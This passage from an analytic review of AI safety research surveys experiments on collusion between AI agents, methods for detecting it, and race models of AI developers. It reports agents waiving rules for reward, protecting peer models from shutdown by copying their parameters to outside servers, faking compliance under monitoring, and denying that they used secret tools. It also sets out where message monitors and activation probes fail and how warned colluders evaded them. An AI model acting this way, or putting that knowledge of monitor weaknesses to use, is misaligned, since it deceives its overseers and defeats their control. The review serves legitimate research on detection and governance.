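| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was needed to start the behaviour but not to sustain it. Whether this was collusion is debatable, since accepting good work based on a summary is a sensible response to a rule that nobody can follow. When Cahyono lifted the character limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The agents were willing to waive a rule together but showed little sign of protecting each other's bad work.

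### Secret channels and secret tools

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, studied teams of AI agents that were supposed to cooperate on jobs such as scheduling meetings, assigning software tasks and moving hospital patients. They gave two agents in a team a private channel and compared the results with teams that had only a public one. For the main comparison, they tested 19 models, with 20 runs each. They tested the pair both with and without instructions to favour themselves.

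The pair gained an advantage over their teammates in 11 of the 19 models without the secret instructions, and in 15 with them. The first result is weak evidence that the channel helped. If the channel made no difference and each model's result were a coin toss, 11 or more would come out positive about 32% of the time, compared with about 1% for 15 or more. The paper's example of a conversation without secret instructions also looks like ordinary teamwork: one agent claims a task and suggests that they avoid duplicates. Agents told to favour themselves sometimes planned to collude and then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

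Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would choose to collude when offered the means. In two four-player games, they offered models a private channel or a secret strategy hint, and described each as unfair to the other players. They offered each tool to each of 12 models 100 or 500 times. Ten models accepted at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused.

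Four smaller models then played with the tools. In a bluffing game called Liar's Bar, players with a private channel challenged 31% of claims, down from 98%, mainly because partners agreed not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32.

### Models that protect other models

The shutdown tests described earlier differ because the protected system may do nothing. In one test, described in Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company called OpenBrain tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models protected some cooperative peers at rates of up to 99%, and also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Some models tried to copy the other model's parameters to an outside server.

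The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause could be a general reluctance to harm others or something like solidarity between AI systems. The earlier replication with a human employee favours the first explanation.

### Communication

The pricing experiments consistently show that agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Cahyono's results point the same way. The GPT-6-Luna agents could write to each other, but none of the 15 pairs explicitly agreed to accept each other's work.

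The results differ more on how much communication adds. The private channel made a large difference in Liar's Bar, where sharing cards has an obvious use, but no clear difference in Nakamura and colleagues' teams without secret instructions. The test by Nakamura and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

Communication can help the honest agents too. In the DeepMind study of 100 agents, the shared library that spread the cheating also let other agents see it and object. The Next Web points out that cutting the channel would have removed this check without preventing the cheating. Developers may therefore do better to make agents' messages visible than to ban them.

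### Same or different models

Mixing models from different developers doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Lee's mixed markets scored 0.31 on average, compared with 0.40 for markets with a single model, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of models mattered more. Gemini and Claude together scored 0.92, higher than either alone, because Gemini always opened with a high price and Claude settled near it. The market with one seller from each of the four developers scored only 0.02, but that drop isn't statistically significant once Lee corrects for having tested seven mixtures.

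*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) also found that, in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In Cahyono's experiment, when a different model replaced one colluder and the reward continued, collusion resumed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. For every pairing, this happened more often than when both agents started fresh.

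Larger differences between AI systems may do more to prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices near the competitive level, but a large language model paired with a smaller one charged 21% more than the competitive price, almost the same as an equal pair. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. This weakens the case for Drexler's proposal if variety means buying several language models, but less so if developers can also use checkers that work in quite different ways.

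### Number of agents

In Keppo and colleagues' markets, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. In Lee's markets with four sellers, Claude's average price was more than 40% above the competitive level. The results for four sellers may differ because the studies used different models. Lee's DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more than the competitive price, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with another DeepSeek model.

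More colluders can make some kinds of collusion easier. Nakamura and colleagues had several agents tell their teammates the same lie, for instance that a colleague was away all week. Each extra liar made the teammates more likely to believe it. A lie can spread despite one honest agent if the rest go with the majority, whereas price collusion can fail when one seller undercuts the others.

### Memory

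The results on memory mostly show that agents collude more when they can see what happened before. In Cahyono's experiment, once the reward had stopped, completely wiping the agents' memory ended collusion in all 45 pairs. Bichler and colleagues' agents priced more competitively with summaries than with full histories, but the agents with summaries also set prices less often, so memory may not explain all of the difference.

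Deleting only part of the memory is much less reliable. Removing past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek. When one colluder was replaced and the reward stopped, the other still accepted unverified work 56–99% of the time, depending on the model, even though its new partner never did.

### Incentives and wording

In nearly every experiment that varies agents' motive to collude, the motive has a large effect on collusion. Cahyono's agents never started colluding without a reward. Keppo and colleagues' agents charged less when their instructions favoured short-term profit. When one agent in a pair had a short horizon and the other a long one, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%.

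Small changes in wording can matter as much as the incentive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the private channel when Zeng and Rudzicz described it as unfair, but always accepted it when they described it neutrally. Removing the instruction to maximise points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hint from 100% to 14% but left its acceptance of the private channel at 100%.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether telling AI agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that it reduced collusion by GPT-5 mini. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini and models from Google and xAI, and found that prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reliably reduce it, but outside enforcement did. The two groups used different markets and different wording, and either could explain why their results differ.

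### Being watched

Agents often behave better when they expect someone to notice, but this condition has the least evidence. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, some models pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, but not otherwise. Zeng and Rudzicz found that some frontier models accepted a secret tool and then denied doing so in a public report. Both results suggest that tests will underestimate collusion if the agents know someone is watching.

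Threats have mixed effects. In Cahyono's experiment, the message naming the violation sharply reduced collusion for GPT-6-Luna but not for the other two models. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, Mistral-7B accepted the private channel 81% of the time after an ethical warning alone, but 42% of the time when a warning about penalties was added. The same addition made a related model, Mixtral, accept the secret hint more often, up from 0% to 52%, and nobody has explained why.

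### What can a staged test show about a catastrophe?

Pricing games show that agents can coordinate without messages, which matters for any plan that relies on preventing communication between them. They don't show that agents will act against their principals, as an AI checker would if it deliberately let a dangerous plan through. A seller's agent that keeps prices high is doing what its owner asked, at the customers' expense.

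Other tests give agents a motive to collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) gave agents on a code-review board a private reason to approve flawed code and a cover story to tell the others. The agents succeeded in 316 of 504 attempts (63%). This rate measures how well models collude when someone sets them up to do it, not how often they would start on their own. Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment has the same limit, because a secret hint told players in Liar's Bar not to challenge their partners.

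Role-play probably explains part of why models accepted secret tools so readily. Liar's Bar is a game about deception, and the offers appeared to come from the game's designer, so a model could reasonably treat them as part of the rules. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the reference to the designer, acceptance of the private channel fell from 100% to 52% for GPT-4.1 and from 100% to 0% for a small Qwen model. Most of the other models that had accepted it still did so nearly every time, so role-play prompted by the designer's offer can't be the whole explanation.

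Tests also can't give a reliable rate for real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of the channel went from 0% to 100% when the description changed, so we can't infer from either number how often it would accept one at work. Even with the right description, 100 refusals in a row wouldn't rule out a model that accepts 3% of the time, since it would have about a 5% chance ($0.97^{100}$) of refusing every time. Among 1,200 agents running that model, about 36 would accept.

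Staged tests are more useful for finding out which conditions make collusion more likely. Cahyono's experiment comes closest to the July 2026 incident, because in both cases agents had a reward to earn and a task they couldn't complete as written, and nobody told them to collude. Making the rule possible to follow stopped the collusion at once, without any monitoring. A developer could run a similar test on much larger groups of agents with internet access, giving some groups solvable tasks and others impossible ones. But an impossible rule doesn't give agents a reason to hide for months or seize control, and none of these experiments gave them one.

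## How well can collusion among AI systems be detected?

In most staged tests, researchers know which agents are colluding because they instructed those agents to collude. An operator monitoring deployed agents has to infer this from the agents' messages, their results, or the models' internal activity, and honest cooperation can look much like collusion in all three.

### What would a detector have to measure?

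*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposes the utility-based definition given earlier and calls anything that meets it weak collusion. Strong collusion also requires both the baseline $\pi$ and the alternative $\pi'$ to be Nash equilibria, meaning no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. A repeated price cartel that punishes cheats can be strong collusion, but a one-off pact that each member would gain by breaking can only be weak.

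The definition doesn't depend on intention, so an observer doesn't have to prove what the agents meant to do. But the observer sees only $\pi'$, what the agents actually did, and also needs to know what they would have done otherwise, what each agent values, and how much the victims lost.

In a market, economic theory can provide a baseline for detecting collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) counts an outcome as collusive if the sellers do better than they would under competition and a third party does worse. Nakamura and colleagues compared their teams' joint result with the best possible one and measured the shortfall, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*. Most real work has no such baseline, because nobody can calculate what an honest team would have produced.

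A detector trained only on colluders and agents that don't coordinate at all may learn to detect coordination rather than collusion. For example, two agents on a committee might message each other privately, agree on a position and then argue for it in the meeting. They may be rigging the vote, or they may have divided up the reading and reached the same view, and the pattern of messages is the same in both cases.

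Researchers mostly grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen collusive case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Reading the messages

The simplest method is to have a person or another model read what the agents write, which can work well when agents are open about what they are doing. In experiments reported in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, by Mohsin and Rahman, agents drifted into approving each other's work without being able to check it, much as Cahyono's agents did. A program that only counted words distinguished these episodes from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.89.

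Collusion is much harder to detect by reading agents' messages when the agents disguise them. Rose and colleagues had four agents play blackjack while two of them secretly passed information through ordinary-sounding table talk. They asked two models to judge 20 collusive games and 20 honest ones.

| Judge and what it received | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, general instructions | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
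| Qwen3-32B, a description of the threat | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, a description of the threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, also examples of this kind of collusion | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, examples of a different kind | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With the right examples, the stronger model made no mistakes. But an operator would have to know in advance what kind of collusion to expect, and 20 honest games are far too few to show that false alarms are rare.

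Other research finds that hidden or vague messages can escape monitors. Motwani and colleagues showed in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) that language models can hide information in natural-sounding text. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with a shared secret aim could recognise each other in a public channel. Of 36 monitor set-ups, 31 caught fewer than half of the successful contacts when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary agents. Finding nothing suspicious in the messages is therefore weak evidence that agents aren't colluding.

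### Testing the results

Competition authorities screen markets for cartels by looking for prices or bids that competing firms would be unlikely to choose. The same method works for pricing programs and doesn't require access to their messages.

One such test uses regret, meaning how much more a seller would have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. The seller in Lee's markets that could have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by undercutting the others had a regret of at least 0.14 a round. A seller that responds well to real competition has a regret close to zero. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang turn this into an audit that should nearly always pass sellers with low regret and fail those with clearly high regret.

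The auditor has to know the seller's costs to calculate regret. A price that looks collusive for a seller with low costs may be the best choice for one with high costs. The follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), found that a regulator who knows very little about costs may miss prices above the competitive level.

Some collusion also leaves each seller's prices looking normal. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) proves that tests of a single seller's price level can be useless against it. If such a test wrongly flags 5% of honest sellers, it also flags exactly 5% of these colluders.

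An auditor can learn more by querying the pricing programs directly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, consider an auditor who can query two frozen programs for the price each would charge after any pair of prices. In their smallest market, each seller has three possible prices, which makes nine pairs. The auditor draws an arrow from each pair to the pair that would follow it.

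In the example of competition, all nine arrows lead straight to the pair in which both sellers charge the low price. In the examples of collusion, seven pairs lead to that low-price pair before both programs return to the high price. The low price is a temporary punishment, and the auditor can see this pattern without knowing costs, demand or the competitive price.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the idea on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, each with 15 possible prices. Their three best measures of the graph's shape had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with a profit-based measure of collusion, so each accounts for roughly a third to a little under half of the variation in collusion by that measure. The graph measures also miss grim-trigger strategies, because the high price never returns after a program undercuts it. In the smallest market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive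 contained a grim-trigger strategy.

Such a graph would be harder to draw for language models, because their choices can depend on a long history of text and they may answer the same question differently each time. Outcome tests also work better for markets than for safety checks, because when an AI reviewer approves a dangerous plan, there is no price to compare with a competitive one.

### Looking inside the models

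As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model's behaviour. Probes had already done well at detecting deception by a single model, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in one group of tests that Rose and colleagues cite. In April 2026, Rose and colleagues extended the method to groups of agents.

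Their training data came from 50 scenarios in 17 fields, such as medicine, finance and the military. In each, a committee of four agents discussed two options and voted. They ran every scenario twice, once with four honest agents and once with two of the four secretly instructed to push a particular option and given a private channel for planning. Every agent ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

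They recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, then fitted a probe to separate colluders from honest agents. The probe amounts to a direction $\mathbf{d}$ in the space of activations. An agent $j$ with average activations $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_j$ gets the score

$$s_j = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_j \cdot \mathbf{d},$$

and a higher score means that its activations look more like a colluder's. The researchers then tried five ways of turning four agents' data into one verdict about the group. The table gives the AUROC of each.

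| Method | What it uses | Committees | Six other tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Deception Split | The average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Asymmetry Probe | A second classifier that reads the scores' mean, variance, range and split | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Sorted Concatenation | A second classifier that reads all four agents' activations, ordered by score | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
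| Activation Alignment | How similar the agents' activations are to each other | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The committee scores are in-distribution because the probe was trained on the same kind of discussion and vote, though never on the field being tested. The other two columns are out of distribution because the researchers applied the probe, without retraining, to 72 runs of tasks such as code review and stock picking, and to 40 blackjack runs. Averaged over those seven activities, the five methods scored between 0.60 and 0.86.

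No method was best on every task. Sorted Concatenation scored 0.86 on code review but 0.37 on a software deployment task, which is worse than guessing. Rose and colleagues suggest running several kinds of method in parallel and raising an alarm if any of them detects collusion. This would catch more collusion but could also cause more false alarms. Five methods that each wrongly flag 1% of honest groups could together flag up to 5% of them.

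A later version of the paper adds three more models and some harder tests. With Llama-3.1-70B, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 on the six other tasks, but it caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false positive rate (the share of honest runs wrongly flagged). The 38% is uncertain because these tasks included only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would put the false positive rate at 2.8%.

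Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With Qwen3-32B and two colluders, the best AUROC on the six tasks was 0.88 in groups of four and 0.64 in groups of eight. When agents colluded without being told to, by approving work they couldn't check, three of the five methods did no better than chance and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73.

### What do the probes detect?

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman argued that probes mostly detect that an agent received instructions to collude, not that it decided to. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents running Qwen3-14B. They also added innocent agents that resemble colluders. Some received the same secret instructions but refused to follow them, and others coordinated privately for an honest reason. The main comparison has 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 innocent runs.

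Mohsin and Rahman describe three pitfalls, one of which is that a test can give away the answer. A detector that examines a committee after the vote can just read the result. A rule that flagged any committee in which somebody voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990, although it used no information from inside the models. The same rule found nothing when it was applied before the vote. They say that the committee test by Rose and colleagues also scored runs after the vote.

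The most serious pitfall in the earlier tests was that every colluder had received instructions to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well just by recognising the instructions. The new benchmark includes refusers, which receive the instructions but do not collude. A probe built to the published recipe could not tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46 (0.5 is chance). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

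They then trained a better probe, whose innocent examples included refusers and honest coordinators. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but it may have been detecting an extra sentence in each refuser's prompt saying that it had declined. When the researchers rescored the same public messages without the secret instructions and private messages, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59% of colluders that had received instructions but never acted on them.

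The last pitfall affects comparisons with monitors that read messages. A probe may beat such a monitor here simply because it has access to evidence that the public discussion doesn't contain. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Even a classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a false positive rate of 1%.

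Given these results, the perfect committee scores are much weaker evidence than they seemed. Before the vote, the published recipe caught only 6% of attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. The vote affects the blackjack and cross-task scores less directly, but those scores also compare agents that had secret instructions with agents that didn't. The same weakness applies to the finding that a blackjack colluder's activations differed from an honest player's as both read the same words, because only the colluder had the code in its context.

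The critique is weaker in three further set-ups, two with other models and one with code review, where the AUROC fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80 when the researchers removed the instructions. Part of any such drop may also come from giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input.

Probes can detect some signal of an agent's own decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions to collude and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best version of the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts.

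The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned collusion. Their instruction-reading probe scored these agents higher than honest ones almost every time (AUROC 0.995). But at the threshold set on the earlier data, it flagged 21–28% of the groups without the hidden goal, along with every group that had it. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the hidden goal.

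### When collusion is rare

Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 between agents is collusive, and a detector catches 90% of collusive exchanges with a false positive rate of 1%. (These numbers are invented.) In a million exchanges, 100 are collusive, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent exchanges, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%.$$

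With a base rate $b$, a catch rate $r$ and a false positive rate $f$, the general formula is

$$\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}.$$

An investigator would have to check about 112 alarms to find one real instance of collusion, compared with about 10,000 exchanges if they were picked at random. But if each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking the alarms from a million exchanges would take nearly 1,700 hours.

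The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| The detector catches 100% of collusion | 1.0% |
| The false positive rate falls to 0.1% | 8% |
| The false positive rate falls to 0.01% | 47% |
| 1 exchange in 100 is collusive | 48% |
| An equally accurate detector with independent errors must agree | 45% |

When collusion is rare, catching more of it barely raises the share of alarms that are correct, because nearly all alarms come from innocent exchanges. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more, but usually means missing more collusion. When Mohsin and Rahman tightened the limit on false positives from 1% to 0.1%, the share of collusion their free-choice probe caught fell from 45% to 24%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that change would raise the share of correct alarms from 0.4% to 2.3%.

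A very low false positive rate is also hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 innocent cases with no false alarms. The largest set of innocent cases in the critique had 3,894. A rate measured on one task also may not apply to another. The threshold that gave 1% false alarms on committees gave 2.5% on code review, and moving a threshold from code review to committees gave 4.0%.

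An operator can raise the base rate of collusion among the agents it checks by focusing on those more likely to collude. Cahyono's experiments and the July 2026 incident both suggest starting with agents that have a reward to earn and a task they can't complete as written. The operator would then be more likely to miss collusion among other agents.

A second detector helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If honest teamwork triggers both, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 1.6% of the alarms raised by both are correct, compared with 45% if their errors were independent. Two detectors that use different kinds of evidence, such as messages and activations, are probably less likely to share errors than two probes trained on the same data.

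Evidence from repeated interactions could help more. Over 50 innocent exchanges, the detector in the example raises half a false alarm on average, compared with 45 correct alarms over 50 collusive ones. If the errors were independent, an honest pair of agents would be easy to tell from a colluding pair. But an honest pair whose way of working looks suspicious once will probably look suspicious again, so the errors won't be fully independent. Rose and colleagues recommend detectors that accumulate evidence over time, but they haven't yet tested one at scale.

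### What can an alarm establish?

An alarm from a current detector is a reason to investigate, and some alarms are stronger evidence than others. Messages in which agents openly discuss breaking a rule together can be direct evidence of collusion. A probe can also reveal that an agent has secret instructions or a hidden goal, which would be useful if an attacker had inserted instructions into the agent's input without its operator's knowledge.

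No published probe can, with few false alarms, reliably distinguish agents that follow instructions to collude from agents that refuse. Punishing every flagged agent would therefore also punish agents that refused. Identifying which agents are responsible is also difficult, and Idowu and colleagues list it as an open problem. In one test by Mohsin and Rahman, a detector identified the exact members of each colluding group, but mostly by recognising which agents had received the instructions.

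Probes need access to the activations of every agent in the group. A developer can get this access for its own models, but not for another company's closed models that its agents interact with online. The detector also has to be running, and OpenAI's reasoning monitor wasn't running during the July 2026 exam.

We can conclude even less from the absence of an alarm than from an alarm. In the example, the chance that an unflagged exchange is collusive is about 1 in 99,000, but mainly because collusion was already rare. The calculation also assumes that colluders don't react to the detector. When Mohsin and Rahman warned agents about the monitor and told colluders to evade it, the detection rate fell from 87% to 55% at the same threshold, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Nobody has yet tested agents trained to evade such a probe.

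The detector in the example misses 10 collusive exchanges in every million. An operator can tolerate that if each miss wastes only a little money. If a single miss could cause a catastrophe, the operator also has to limit what agents could do by colluding undetected.

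## Does competition between developers raise the risk?

Monitoring AI agents and limiting what they can do takes time and computing power. A developer that fears losing to a rival may decide that it can't spare either. There is much more evidence on this problem from mathematical models than from real companies. In most of the models, competition makes a catastrophe more likely, but their results differ on how much, and on whether rivals should know about each other's progress.

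### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

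A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A team with $e=0$ therefore doesn't care who wins safely, while one with $e=1$ thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below $s-\Delta$. The follower would then win and get about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s$. So it overtakes whenever

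$$s-\Delta > (1-e)s, \quad\text{which means}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to $\Delta/e$ without losing. Any higher, and a less careful follower wins. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader's choice is

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

Armstrong and his co-authors give this formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, reach it as a special case of a more general model. They also find that the follower's safety is $1-e$ times the leader's, which fits the derivation because $s-\Delta$ equals $(1-e)s$ when the follower is indifferent.

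With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.4, and it would prefer that to the leader's victory, which is worth only 0.3 to it. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

In this model, the teams' skill affects the risk only through the lead one has over the other, so a close race between two brilliant teams is as dangerous as an equally close race between two mediocre ones. If the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 and enmity stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%.

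### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. They compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

When nobody knows anything, all $n$ teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than letting a rival win. But the team also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

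$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

again capped at 1. The next table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from their formulas with $\mu=2$.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
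| 5 teams, $e=0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, $e=1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Having more teams usually increases the danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the average gap between the best two of $n$ teams is $\mu/(n+1)$, so the top two are usually closer together when more teams compete.

Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities increases the risk. A team that knows nothing about its own capability has less reason to take risks, because it may already be winning. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but they seldom win. If everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader takes risks when a rival is close behind.

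Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win by taking risks. With $\mu=6$ and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. When skill matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both $\mu$ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private.

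### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues make the higher score an advantage rather than a guarantee. If two teams' scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}},$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if $m=1$, 77% if $m=6$ and 98% if $m=20$.

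When a race is less decisive, a team gains less by cutting corners, so risk usually falls. The effect of information also changes. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and race harder. In the case the researchers plot, public information is riskier than private information only when $m$ is above about 6. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

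Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing key results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It later went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable. The case fits the model, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, and it took place during a war.

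They also consider races in which either team can cause a disaster, not just the winner. Each team then controls only part of the total risk, so it has less reason to be careful. If both teams contribute equally to safety, enmity is 0.5, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each team chooses a safety level a quarter lower than it would if only the winner could cause a disaster (as long as the cap of 1 on safety levels doesn't apply).

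### Can competition cancel out safety research?

Better safety research may not make a race between AI developers much safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies respond to a safety breakthrough by taking more risks to get ahead. The added risk can cancel the entire safety benefit, whereas drivers with seatbelts, who may also take more risks, usually keep some of it.

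The two-team race shows how. Suppose a breakthrough adds $b$ to every team's safety without slowing anyone down. A team that chooses precautions $s$ now has a total safety of $s+b$. The follower overtakes if

$$s+b-\Delta > (1-e)(s+b), \quad\text{which means}\quad s+b > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The highest total safety the leader can maintain is still $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a breakthrough that adds 0.2 to safety, the leader halves its precautions from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster stays at 60%.

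By then the follower has given up all its precautions and can't go any faster, so a breakthrough worth 0.3 would lower the chance of disaster to 50%. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that small safety improvements may help most when companies care least about safety and are already going as fast as they can.

The effect depends on the kind of breakthrough. If a breakthrough halves the speed lost to precautions, the same leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4 without slowing down further.

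### How much slower would developers go together?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models two separate reasons for labs to race. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

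Suppose the chance of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the total hazard, and one more month of delay reduces $H$ by $V$. If $N$ labs follow a common rule, one of them will win the prize anyway, so a month of delay lowers the prize's present value to them only by the monthly discount rate $r$. They accept another month if $V$ is at least $r$.

A lab deciding alone counts only its own share of the benefit, $V/N$. Delay costs it $r$ plus some of its chance of winning, which is worth $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. Here $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. Multiplying both sides by $N$ shows that the lab accepts another month only if

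$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Gan sets $N=3$, $r=0.25\%$, $\kappa=0.075$ and $\pi=0.5$. With these values, the threshold for waiting another month is 0.25% under a common rule and about 8.3% for a racing lab. If another month would cut the hazard by 5 percentage points, all three labs would want to wait together, but none would wait alone.

| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
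|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose $\kappa$ to make three labs race at the assumed speed, so these results aren't forecasts. The split between the two reasons is also uncertain. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but if the labs already count the full hazard of their own research, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap.

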